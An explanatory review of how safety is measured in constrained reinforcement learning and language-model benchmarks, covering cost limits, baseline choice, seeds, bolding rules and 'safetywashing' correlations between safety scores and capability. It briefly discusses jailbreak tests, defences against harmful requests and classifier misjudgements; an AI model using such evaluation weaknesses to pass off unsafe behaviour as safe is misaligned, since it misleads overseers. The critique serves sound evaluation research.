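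Averaging over training runs can also hide failures. At the same level, a method called WCSAC had an average cost of 3.49 over three runs. Some runs ignored the forbidden area and the rest incurred no cost, so at least one must have exceeded the limit to produce that average.

The formal model allows stricter requirements, such as a limit on the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes (the worst 10%, for example). WCSAC and *TRC* (2023) both use this limit. Measured over the worst 2.5% of episodes, the imaginary robot above would have a cost of 1,000 instead of 25. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an even stricter requirement, a limit that the agent must satisfy at every step, which researchers have proposed for planetary exploration and healthcare. These limits don't help if the cost function is crude. In Safety Gym, a robot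 incurs a cost of 1 whether it nudges a vase or collides with a moving obstacle.

### Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD

Later benchmarks kept the two objectives but changed what they reported. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym, then tested 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Its main table divides return by PPO's return and cost by the cost limit, so a cost of 1.00 is exactly at the limit. The table uses grey for results over the limit and green for the highest return within it.

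This is easier to read than Safety Gym's violation score, but the table has no cost rate. Ji and colleagues cover training in a separate chart, which shows how often each method's costs were well above or well below the limit. They found that PPO-Lagrangian's costs swung more widely than CPO's, which the table does not show.

The green mark favours agents that use up their safety allowance. On a task in which a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, two methods shared the best permitted return, 0.55, and one of them had a cost of 0.94. TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.53 and a cost of 0.15, but its lower cost doesn't count towards the mark. The mark can also go to an agent that does almost nothing. When the Car robot had to press buttons, only two of the eight constrained methods stayed within the cost limit, and the better of them got 1% of PPO's return.

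Ji and colleagues compared their code with other versions of the same algorithms using a composite score of average return divided by average cost across ten tasks. Their version of CPO scored 0.56. It broke the cost limit on all four navigation tasks, by between 10% and 75%, but its average cost of 0.90 looks safe because its costs were very low on some of the six speed-limited tasks. Averaging costs this way defeats the purpose of a limit, because being careful on one task doesn't make up for a collision on another.

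*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sets the limit on average cost to zero. Since costs can't be negative, the average can be zero only if the chance of any cost is zero, so a disaster in one episode out of 40 would count as a failure. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a zero limit for the same reason and also reports each method's probability of being safe.

Zhao and colleagues found that CPO, a CPO variant and the Lagrangian methods struggled to reach zero. The Lagrangian methods often gave up a lot of reward, especially with more complex robots. This is probably partly because, with a limit of zero, *C*(π) − *d* can never be negative, so in the standard version the penalty weight λ can rise but never fall.

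GUARD reports reward, cost and cost rate relative to TRPO, so it includes the measure of harm during training that Safety-Gymnasium's main table omits. It also caps normalised reward at 1. Without a cap, a single extreme result can dominate an average. In Safety-Gymnasium, for example, one constrained method earned 5.30 times PPO's return on a box-pushing task, a ratio that reflects PPO's poor performance more than the constrained method's merit.

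The ranking in GUARD depends on the choice of tasks. In their overview, Zhao and colleagues say that methods that correct each action before the robot takes it can reduce safety violations further than CPO or the Lagrangian methods. But when they averaged results over four selected test suites, the Lagrangian methods were the safest and the action-correcting methods the least safe. Action correction worked with simple robots but failed with complex ones.

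### Measuring harm during training

The final policy's score leaves out what happened during training. This matters little in a simulator but a great deal when a robot learns in a factory. The cost rate, which averages costs over training, captures some of this. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can average away a bad start. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, instead measures how far costs exceed the limit over all of training.

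Eckel and colleagues are more concerned about long stretches of unsafe behaviour. They compare two paths with similar total costs. One agent spends eight consecutive steps in the forbidden area, while the other repeatedly crosses the edge but never stays inside for more than three steps at a time. They consider the first path more harmful and less informative, because the second agent learns where the boundary is.

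Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), first divides the longest unsafe stretch in each episode by the episode's length. An episode of 50 steps whose longest unsafe stretch is 10 has a value of 0.2. EMCC then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages these over a third of the training period. It can also keep only the worst batches, such as the worst tenth.

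At the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC stayed in the forbidden area for much longer at a time. The true gap may be larger, because CPO's figure is the worst of ten episodes in each batch, while WCSAC collected only one episode per batch. On another task, Eckel and colleagues say that a Lagrangian method explored less safely at first than a rival, with an EMCC of 0.85 against 0.76. That comparison is weaker because the difference in batch size makes the Lagrangian method look less safe.

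EMCC can also mislead when read alone. At three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training because it went straight through the forbidden area and spent little time inside. Its final policies broke the limit at all three. In a Safety-Gymnasium task, SAC-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training, although a third of its training steps were unsafe and its final cost was 182.4 against a limit of 25. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which would reveal the problem in both cases. A developer who trained an agent only to lower its EMCC might get one that breaks the rules often but briefly.

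### Did the benchmark keep researchers on expected costs?

Limits on expected cost are common. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most methods based on constrained Markov decision processes work with cumulative cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorted 46 representative entries by the kind of limit they used. Of these, 22 limited the expected total cost, and the other 24 used six other kinds of limit, such as a limit at every step.

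The dates of these works are consistent with Safety Gym having had some influence. Up to 2019, four of the 12 entries used an expected-cost limit, and one of the four was Safety Gym's own paper. From 2020 onwards, 18 of 34 did. Six of the eight entries with a fixed limit that the agent must obey at every step date from 2019 or earlier. But Wachi and colleagues chose representative works rather than counting the whole field, so a shift from a third to about half is weak evidence.

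Mathematical convenience is a strong rival explanation for the use of expected cost. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so researchers can combine the two in a Lagrangian and reuse most of the existing theory and code. The standard book on these models dates from 1999, and CPO came out two years before Safety Gym. Several of the later papers in the expected-cost group prove theorems and have no public code listed, so robot scores probably had little influence on their choice. Limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state are much harder to work with, and most researchers who use them resort to approximations or extra assumptions.

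Software also helps to keep the format in use. According to Wachi and colleagues, the easiest way to start is with a shared library, and the main libraries mostly cover limits on total cost, either on average or in every episode. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) extends the format to nine industrial problems, including power-grid planning and chemical blending, and gives each one a separate cost signal so that it works with OmniSafe, one of these libraries. The paper also describes constrained Markov decision processes as keeping a policy within safe outcomes "at all times". An expected-cost limit doesn't guarantee that, and the format may have become so familiar that people forget how weak the guarantee is.

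The safety guarantee varies with the kind of limit. Of the 17 expected-cost entries in the survey whose agents learn by acting in their environment, only one guarantees safety during training. Seven of the eight entries with a fixed limit at every step do. Most researchers may have chosen expected costs because the mathematics was easier, but that choice also left them mostly with methods that aim for safety after training. A table of final policies understates this sacrifice because it leaves out harm done during training.

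*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) shows how a benchmark can influence what researchers report even when they build a different kind of method. The paper presents FOCAL, which learns from recorded data and uses information about which individual states are safe. It nevertheless evaluates FOCAL by average cost per episode, following the protocol of DSRL, a benchmark that includes Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The paper uses this measure "to enable consistent comparison with existing baselines" and acknowledges that the results don't measure safety state by state. Researchers comparing the published scores therefore can't tell whether FOCAL keeps individual states any safer than competing methods do.

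## How much does the choice of baseline decide which method wins?

Researchers who claim that a new method is safer or more capable also set up the comparison behind that claim. They decide which rival methods to include, how well to tune them, what cost limit to set, how many times to repeat each training run, and which result to print in bold. In recent safe reinforcement learning papers, changing one of these choices often changes the winner.

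*CRAX* is a useful place to start because it compares existing methods rather than promoting a new one. It tests seven safe methods, plus ordinary PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each method was run with ten random seeds, the starting numbers that fix the chance events in a training run. An agent counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

The methods differ mainly in how they handle cost. PPO-Cost subtracts it from the reward. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID adjust a penalty during training, and P3O raises its penalty whenever the agent exceeds the cost limit. PPO-Sauté lets the agent observe how much of its cost allowance remains. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can change the policy. CRPO improves reward while the agent is within the limit and reduces cost when it isn't.

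In the table, a method wins a task when it earns the highest reward among the safe agents, and "safe" is the percentage of the eight tasks on which a method met the limit.

| Method | Total wins | Wins at level 1 | Wins at level 2 | Wins at level 3 | Average safe | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 71% | 62% | 75% | 75% |
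| FOCOPS | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 83% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| CRPO | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 58% | 75% | 62% | 38% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 96% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12% | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 79% | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 38% | 25% | 12% |

No method leads on every measure. P3O has the most wins, while PPO-Lagrangian is safe most often. A reader who counts wins only among methods that are safe on 80% of tasks would choose FOCOPS. One of P3O's wins came on the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk without putting certain feet on the ground. P3O's reward there was 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO, which did not account for the rule.

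The pass mark can also change how many wins a method gets. Most of these methods aim for a cost of 25, so their final costs are often very close to it. At the hardest level, CRPO had costs of 25.0, 25.2, 25.3 and 25.9 on four tasks and failed all four. With a pass mark of 26, its safety rate at that level would rise from 38% to 88%. Its total wins would rise from three to five, and those of FOCOPS would drop from six to five.

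### Choosing the rivals

An author can make a method look good by comparing it with one that is easy to beat. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. They found 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. They also found widespread signs that researchers left negative results unpublished. These problems may be more or less common in safe reinforcement learning, but researchers there have the same reasons to choose a weak baseline.

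Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, trained simulated robots to walk, with a separate controller that takes over when the robot is about to lose its balance. On a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, they report 255 times fewer falls in training than PPO, or about 15 against 3,899. PPO has no protection against falling, and the 255 mostly reflects how often it falls, so it is a defensible reference point but a poor basis for the headline number. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which do try to limit falls, averaged 9 and 17 falls. SafeExplorer still earned about 40% more reward than either, which is a good result. However, it also starts with a trained recovery controller that the other two don't have.

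Daneshmand and colleagues also rewrote two published recovery methods to run inside their own training code. On a four-legged robot called Ant, these versions fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times, more than unprotected PPO at 37,600. They explain that Ant's recovery controller often fails, which traps the agent in a cycle of unsafe states. They label these versions as ports and use them to test one difference, how each method learns from the steps the recovery controller takes. That use is defensible, but the results are weak evidence of how the original methods would perform in their own code.

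*SB-TRPO* compares a new method with ten others but omits CRPO and two related methods because their code isn't public. This reason is common but fairly weak here, because the paper criticises CRPO by name for sacrificing task performance, and CRPO's basic rule is short enough that the CRAX developers wrote their own version. That version won three of their 24 comparisons, one more than PPO-Lagrangian, which *SB-TRPO* includes. CRPO might still have done badly in SB-TRPO's tests, which used a cost limit of zero rather than CRAX's 25.

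A method can win or lose depending on which version of the same baseline algorithm it is compared with. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added a reward bonus to PPO-Lagrangian based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. On a simulated racetrack, they measured how often an episode's cost exceeded four times the limit, which they call a catastrophe. Their method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. A PPO-Lagrangian baseline with closely matched settings had a rate of 2.5%, which is 5.5 percentage points lower, while another with a different starting penalty and number of updates had a rate of 18.3%, which is 10.3 points higher.

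Tetteh and Fleming publish both comparisons and treat neither as evidence about safety, partly because no agent finished any of the route's seven stages. This is the right approach. If they had included only the second baseline, the paper would have looked like a success.

### Tuning them

A baseline can also lose because nobody tuned it well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues tested popular learning algorithms on simulated robots, varying the neural network size, reward scale, codebase and other details. These details affected how well the baselines performed, and the same setting could matter much more for one algorithm than for another. Henderson and colleagues therefore asked researchers to report every setting for the baselines as well as for the new method.

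The CRAX developers took most of their settings from software tuned for robots that walk without safety limits. They then varied the settings on three tasks, with three seeds each. One setting, the PPO clip, limits how much a single update can change the probabilities of the agent's actions. FOCOPS doesn't use it. These are the rewards at the easiest level after 300 million steps:

| Task | FOCOPS, default settings | PPO-Lagrangian, default clip of 0.3 | PPO-Lagrangian, clip of 0.1 |
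|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Point Push | 50.3 | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| Reacher Reach | 112.9 | 38.0 | 108.7 |

With PPO-Lagrangian's clip at its default, FOCOPS leads on all three tasks. With a clip of 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian is far ahead on Point Push and about level on the other two, and it stays within the cost limit on all three. Changing one of FOCOPS's settings also raised its Point Push reward, from 52.8 to 71.2 in a longer sweep. A fair comparison would tune both methods, and three seeds aren't enough to say which would win.

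Giving every method the same settings can still favour one of them. When the developers increased a setting that encourages agents to try varied actions, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push rose from 25.3 to 70.1, while FOCOPS's fell from 50.3 to 29.3. Which of the two wins therefore depends on the value an author chooses for both.

Cost hardly changed in these experiments. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Point Goal and Point Push in all but one configuration. Poor tuning therefore made these methods less useful but not less safe. In a joint table, that loss of usefulness looks like an alignment tax, although much of it comes from badly chosen settings. The main CRAX comparison is defensible because the developers had no method of their own to favour and published the sweeps. However, it ranks the methods at mostly default settings rather than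 at their best.

### Setting the cost limit

SB-TRPO's developers set the cost limit to zero for every baseline. They argue that some violations, such as a robot hitting a person, have no acceptable frequency. If so, the finished agents should be judged against a limit of zero, but it is less clear that the baselines should be trained with that limit, since most of them are suited to positive ones. The developers note that a zero limit makes Lagrangian methods very sensitive to the penalty's starting value, but they kept the software library's default settings.

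They also tried a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the rival methods became much less safe without earning much more reward, and on the harder ones they earned modestly more but were clearly less safe. This supports the choice of zero, though a limit of 2 or 5 would have been a more informative test, because a rival might learn better with a limit slightly above zero and still finish with very few violations.

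In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) set a different cost limit for each task, from 5 to 40, with higher limits for harder tasks. Their agents had to learn what is unsafe from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. To justify the varying limits, they retrained the agents with a limit of 20 on every task. The return of PPO-Lagrangian, which they gave the true costs as a reference, fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button. The return of their own method, PbCRL, fell from 3.20 to 1.77 on Push and from 8.73 to 1.78 on Button.

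Returns did collapse, but Li and colleagues overstate this when they say that returns fell to near zero and the methods became indistinguishable. Three of the four methods kept returns of about 1.8 to 2.6, and their costs still differed. Of the rival methods on Push, PPO-BT averaged a cost of 28.21, well over the limit, while RLSF averaged 14.42.

The limit also affects which method wins. The next table uses the published averages for the three methods that learn from comparisons. Among those within the limit, the method with the highest return wins. The table leaves out the Goal task, whose limit was already 20.

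| Task | Original limit | Winner at the original limit | Winner at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | PbCRL | RLSF |
| Walker2d | 5 | PPO-BT | PbCRL |
| Humanoid | 5 | PbCRL | PbCRL |
| Push | 35 | PbCRL | RLSF |
| Button | 40 | PbCRL | PbCRL |

The winner changes on three of the five tasks. RLSF wins two tasks only because PbCRL misses the limit by less than 1, a gap that could easily be noise. Setting a separate limit for each task is still defensible, because a single limit can be too loose to matter on an easy task and nearly impossible to meet on a hard one. In CRAX, for example, even PPO stayed under 25 on two of the easiest-level tasks. But an author who sets each limit after seeing the results can pick the winner of each task, so readers need to see results at more than one limit, which Li and colleagues provide.

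### Repeating the runs

Henderson and colleagues also ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. None of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used more than five seeds.

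If a paper compares only two averages, a change that does nothing will appear to help about half the time by chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting a range of uncertainty with the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs so that one freak result can't decide a comparison. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed when Agarwal's team applied these tools to Atari 100k, a video-game benchmark that gives agents little practice.

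To find out how many seeds they needed, the CRAX developers ran every method 20 times on the eight tasks at the easiest level. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average in each direction. This fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, then shrank slowly as more seeds were added. So if a method averaged 100 over three seeds, its interval would run from about 60 to 140.

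Results from a few seeds can also look more reliable than they are. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. The main comparison used ten seeds, which is a defensible compromise, although intervals of about 30% remained on the hardest tasks. This much repetition was slow on older benchmarks. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and the developers estimate that an equivalent run on Safety-Gymnasium would take nearly a year.

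Results from five seeds can still be misleading. Daneshmand and colleagues tested a partial version of SafeExplorer to find out which of its components mattered. It scored 3,870 on HalfCheetah with five seeds but 2,608 with ten, about a third less. They report both scores and warn that the component's apparent benefit depends on the batch of seeds.

Tetteh and Fleming provide an even clearer example. In the hardest setting of a driving simulator, their method reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%, a gain of 12.2 percentage points, with ten seeds for each method. They then trained a second set of agents with the same set-up. Its catastrophe rates differed from those of the first set by 7.5 points in the easy setting, 6.8 in the medium and 8.2 in the hard. On the four hard-setting seeds the two sets shared, the difference was 11.5 points, nearly as large as the gain.

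The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction is detectable but the size is imprecise, which seems fair. Their allocation of seeds is harder to defend, because they used ten in the hard setting but only three in the easy one, where the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every run of one method is worse than every run of the other, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Their test therefore can't give strong evidence of harm in the easy setting, however large the harm is.

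### Printing a winner in bold

After getting the results, an author still has to decide what counts as best. The SB-TRPO paper reports two measures designed for a limit of zero violations. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The paper bolds the highest safe reward among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%.

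On the Point Goal task, FOCOPS had a safe reward of 2.2 and SB-TRPO had 1.6. FOCOPS was ineligible because only 34% of its episodes were safe, compared with 68% for SB-TRPO. With a cut-off of 30%, FOCOPS would have been in bold. With a cut-off of 70%, SB-TRPO would also have been ineligible, and the best remaining method would have been TRPO-Lagrangian, with a safe reward of 0.09.

Some cut-off is reasonable, since few people would accept a robot that is safe only a third of the time. But 50% is arbitrary, and it is hard to reconcile with the argument that no violation is acceptable. The full table includes the ineligible results, so readers can apply a stricter rule.

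### Baselines for language-model defences

Researchers who try to make a language model safer face the same choices. The simplest baseline is the same model with no defence, which shows whether the defence does anything at all. A harder one is the same model with a short instruction to refuse dangerous requests, which costs almost nothing to write. A third gives a rival method as much computing power as the new one uses. An invented example shows how much can depend on this:

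| System | Harmful requests answered | Exam questions correct | Computing per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 80% | 1 unit |
| Safety instruction | 15% | 79% | 1 unit |
| New defence | 10% | 76% | 4 units |
| Safety instruction, best of several replies | 8% | 79% | 4 units |

The new defence looks excellent compared with the undefended model, because it cuts harmful answers by 30 percentage points. Compared with the safety instruction, it cuts them by only 5 points, while scoring 3 points lower on the exam and using four times as much computing. The last system uses the same amount of computing as the new defence to write several replies and choose the safest. It does at least as well as the new defence on both safety and exam performance, and better on at least one.

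Comparing a defence with an undefended model is reasonable for testing whether a new idea works at all, but not for claiming that people should use it. The defences being compared should also get equal compute for training. If a defence involves extra training on 50,000 examples, some of its benefit may come from the extra training itself, and comparing it with another defence trained on as many examples would help to separate that effect from the effect of the method.

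The attacks matter as much as the rivals, and defences that researchers tested only against fixed attacks have often looked stronger than they were.

The choice of measure can affect even a reasonable comparison, as a small language-model experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with their method, PbCRL, and three others, including Safe RLHF, an established method that learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm. These are strong baselines, although none is a simple safety instruction. When another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies, PbCRL's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF. On the learned harm score, where lower is better, the two were almost equal, at −3.03 and −2.97, so an author could report either a clear gain in safety or virtually none.

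### Why a second score gives authors more freedom

Joint reporting gives authors more options in every choice described so far. An author with one score can tune a rival method well or badly. With two scores, the author can also tune it for reward, which may make it look unsafe, or for safety, which may make it look too cautious. Daneshmand and colleagues faced this choice with their own method, in which one setting controls how strongly the robot imitates successful recoveries. On HalfCheetah, a value of 0.01 gave the highest reward but 142 falls, while 0.001 gave 33 falls. They chose 0.001, which is sensible for a method meant to prevent falls, but the same experiment could have justified 0.01 in a paper about performance.

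A second score also gives a new method another chance to win by luck. If the method is exactly as good as its rival, it will come out ahead half the time on a single score, but three-quarters of the time on at least one of two independent scores. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate helps, but running it on both scores raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

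In safe reinforcement learning, the cost and reward scores often aren't independent, because an agent that happens to learn a timid policy may score low on both. In Tetteh and Fleming's hard driving setting, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, against 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian, so part of the safety gain may come from cars that did very little. If noise always improved one score while worsening the other, an equally good method would beat its rival on exactly one score every time, and its author could always highlight that score as a win.

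Requiring a new method to beat the baseline on both scores in the same table has the opposite effect. A method that is only as good as the baseline then wins by luck a quarter of the time if the scores are independent, and never if they always move in opposite directions. The extra column therefore makes a false claim of improvement easier or harder depending on the rule for winning, and an author who hasn't committed to a rule in advance can choose one after seeing the results.

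## Do safety scores measure safety or capability?

A safety column is useful only if it gives readers information that the capability column doesn't. If larger models do better on a safety test simply because its questions are hard, a developer can train a larger model and announce the higher score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. To find out which tests allow this, they measured how closely each safety score tracked capability across dozens of language models.

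### Measuring the overlap

They began with a table of each model's scores on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

Principal component analysis then reduced the 12 columns to one number per model. If *B* is the rescaled table and *v* is a list of 12 weights whose squares add up to 1, then *Bv* gives a weighted sum of each model's scores. The first principal component is the *v* that maximizes the variance of these sums across the models, and Ren and colleagues used each model's resulting sum as its capability score. If every pair of tests had the same positive correlation, each weight would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every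 test would score about 3.5. The chat models' actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The last step was to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by a safety test, and compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, this is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher one always meant a safer model, and they call the result the test's capabilities correlation.

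They treat correlations below 40% as low and compare high ones with 67.5%, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests. This is a little unfair to the safety tests, because a test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with any single test. The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 83% with the capability score, although that figure is inflated because each test is part of the score. A safety test at about 80% therefore behaves much like an ordinary capability test, while one at 60% is harder to classify.

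### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The single capability score captured 71% of the variation in test results among the chat models and 78% among the base models. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
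|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Picking the true answer over a common misconception | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 79% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Withholding harmful answers when prompts try to get round the model's safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | Getting questions relevant to biological weapons wrong | −88% |

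Ren and colleagues counted around half of the safety tests as closely tracking capability. A test's topic was a poor predictor of whether it did. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, has ambiguous questions, which don't contain enough information to answer, and others that do contain the answer. Its capabilities correlation was −37% on the ambiguous questions and 77% on the answerable ones. The test's creators included the answerable questions as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure.

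The correlation also depended on the scoring rule. TruthfulQA's 81% comes from its multiple-choice version. When models wrote their own answers and a judge scored only whether the answers were true, the correlation fell to 33%, probably because a weak model can stay truthful by saying it has no comment. When the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 73%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the sample consisted of models such as Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen-1.5, which are far behind current ones. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so they weren't independent. With only 26 models, the smaller correlations are also imprecise. For example, the correlation for jailbreaks written by people was −31%, with an approximate 95% interval of roughly −63% to 10%. The correlations above 75% are much more precise.

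### How the Brier score absorbs accuracy

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust an answer. One common measure is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A lower score is better.

Suppose a model has confidence *c* in a group of answers and gets a share *p* of them right. Its Brier score for the group is

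*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right measures calibration. The second, called the refinement term, doesn't contain the model's confidence at all, and once *p* is above one half it shrinks as accuracy rises. Two invented models show what this can do:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in every answer | 60% | 99% |
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
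| Calibration term | 0 | 0.008 |
| Refinement term | 0.240 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.098 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies, yet its Brier score is less than half of Model A's, and a lower score is better. The alternative is root mean squared calibration error, which averages the squared gap between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels and takes the square root. It is 0 for Model A and 0.09 for Model B, so it correctly ranks Model A as better calibrated.

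The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 96% between chat models' accuracy and their Brier scores, but only 20% between accuracy and calibration error. Both figures use MMLU accuracy instead of the 12-test capability score. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15%. But changing the metric doesn't always help this much. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation with calibration error was 48%, above their 40% cutoff for a low correlation.

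### Who benefits from the confusion

Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing. The first is association. People tend to accept a paper as safety research because it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even if the same paper from another group would pass for ordinary capability research. The second is public relations, since a company under pressure from the public or regulators can report safety scores that were going to rise anyway. The third is grant applications, where researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work if that is what the funder supports.

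All three are plausible, and the last two follow from the incentives in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but Ren and colleagues argue for all three without measuring any of them. Their correlations show that a developer could pass off capability as safety on many tests, but not how often developers have done so or whether they knew they were doing it.

### What the correlation leaves open

A high capabilities correlation may mean that the test measures capability rather than safety, or that capability makes models safer. For example, a model that knows more about drug interactions should give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, and a good safety test should show that. We can't tell from the rank correlation alone which explanation is right.

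Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve as models grow, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that growth won't fix. That advice is sensible for someone choosing a research project but less useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot. The hospital needs to know how often each chatbot gives dangerous advice today, whatever the reason.

A correlation across models also doesn't show whether a safety method works. Suppose five models have capability scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and their safety scores rank them in the same order, so the capabilities correlation is 100%. A team then uses a new training method that raises every model's safety score by 8 points without changing capability. The correlation is still 100%, even though the method worked on all five models. This is why the Brier score can be a reasonable choice for comparing calibration methods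 on one model, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. If a method changes only the model's confidence and not its answers, any improvement in the score can't come from higher accuracy.

They reply that a rule to hold the model constant won't last once a score becomes popular. For example, early work on classifying blurred or noisy images used metrics that adjusted for ordinary accuracy, but later work drifted away from them. But they also say that researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs commonly hold the model constant. With one example on each side, it is hard to say how quickly researchers abandon such rules.

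Capability can distort safety results even when the starting model is fixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave four small chat models extra training on harmless tasks, then sent them 1,840 harmful requests. One task was to answer school science questions with a single letter. After this training, the four-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The model's measured rate of harmful replies was 27% before the training and 49% in the version that did best on the science questions.

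SafeLoRA, a variant of the training meant to preserve safety, lowered that rate to between 4% and 6%. But it also made the replies more coherent, so part of the apparent safety gain probably came from giving the classifier replies it could judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety for this reason.

Strong negative correlations need the same scrutiny as strong positive ones. The hazardous-knowledge score is a reversed exam mark, so its correlation with capability is negative, but at −88% it is slightly stronger than the 82% for ETHICS. Ren and colleagues consider the score unlikely to enable safetywashing because a developer can't improve it by making a model more capable. That is true, but a developer can improve it by making the model worse at everything. The test is useful for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge, as long as another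 score measures what else the model has lost.

Nor is a correlation near zero a mark of quality. A test that scored models by tossing coins would have one too.

### Newer measurements on AI agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis for agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

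R-Judge, one of the four, asks a model to read records of agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

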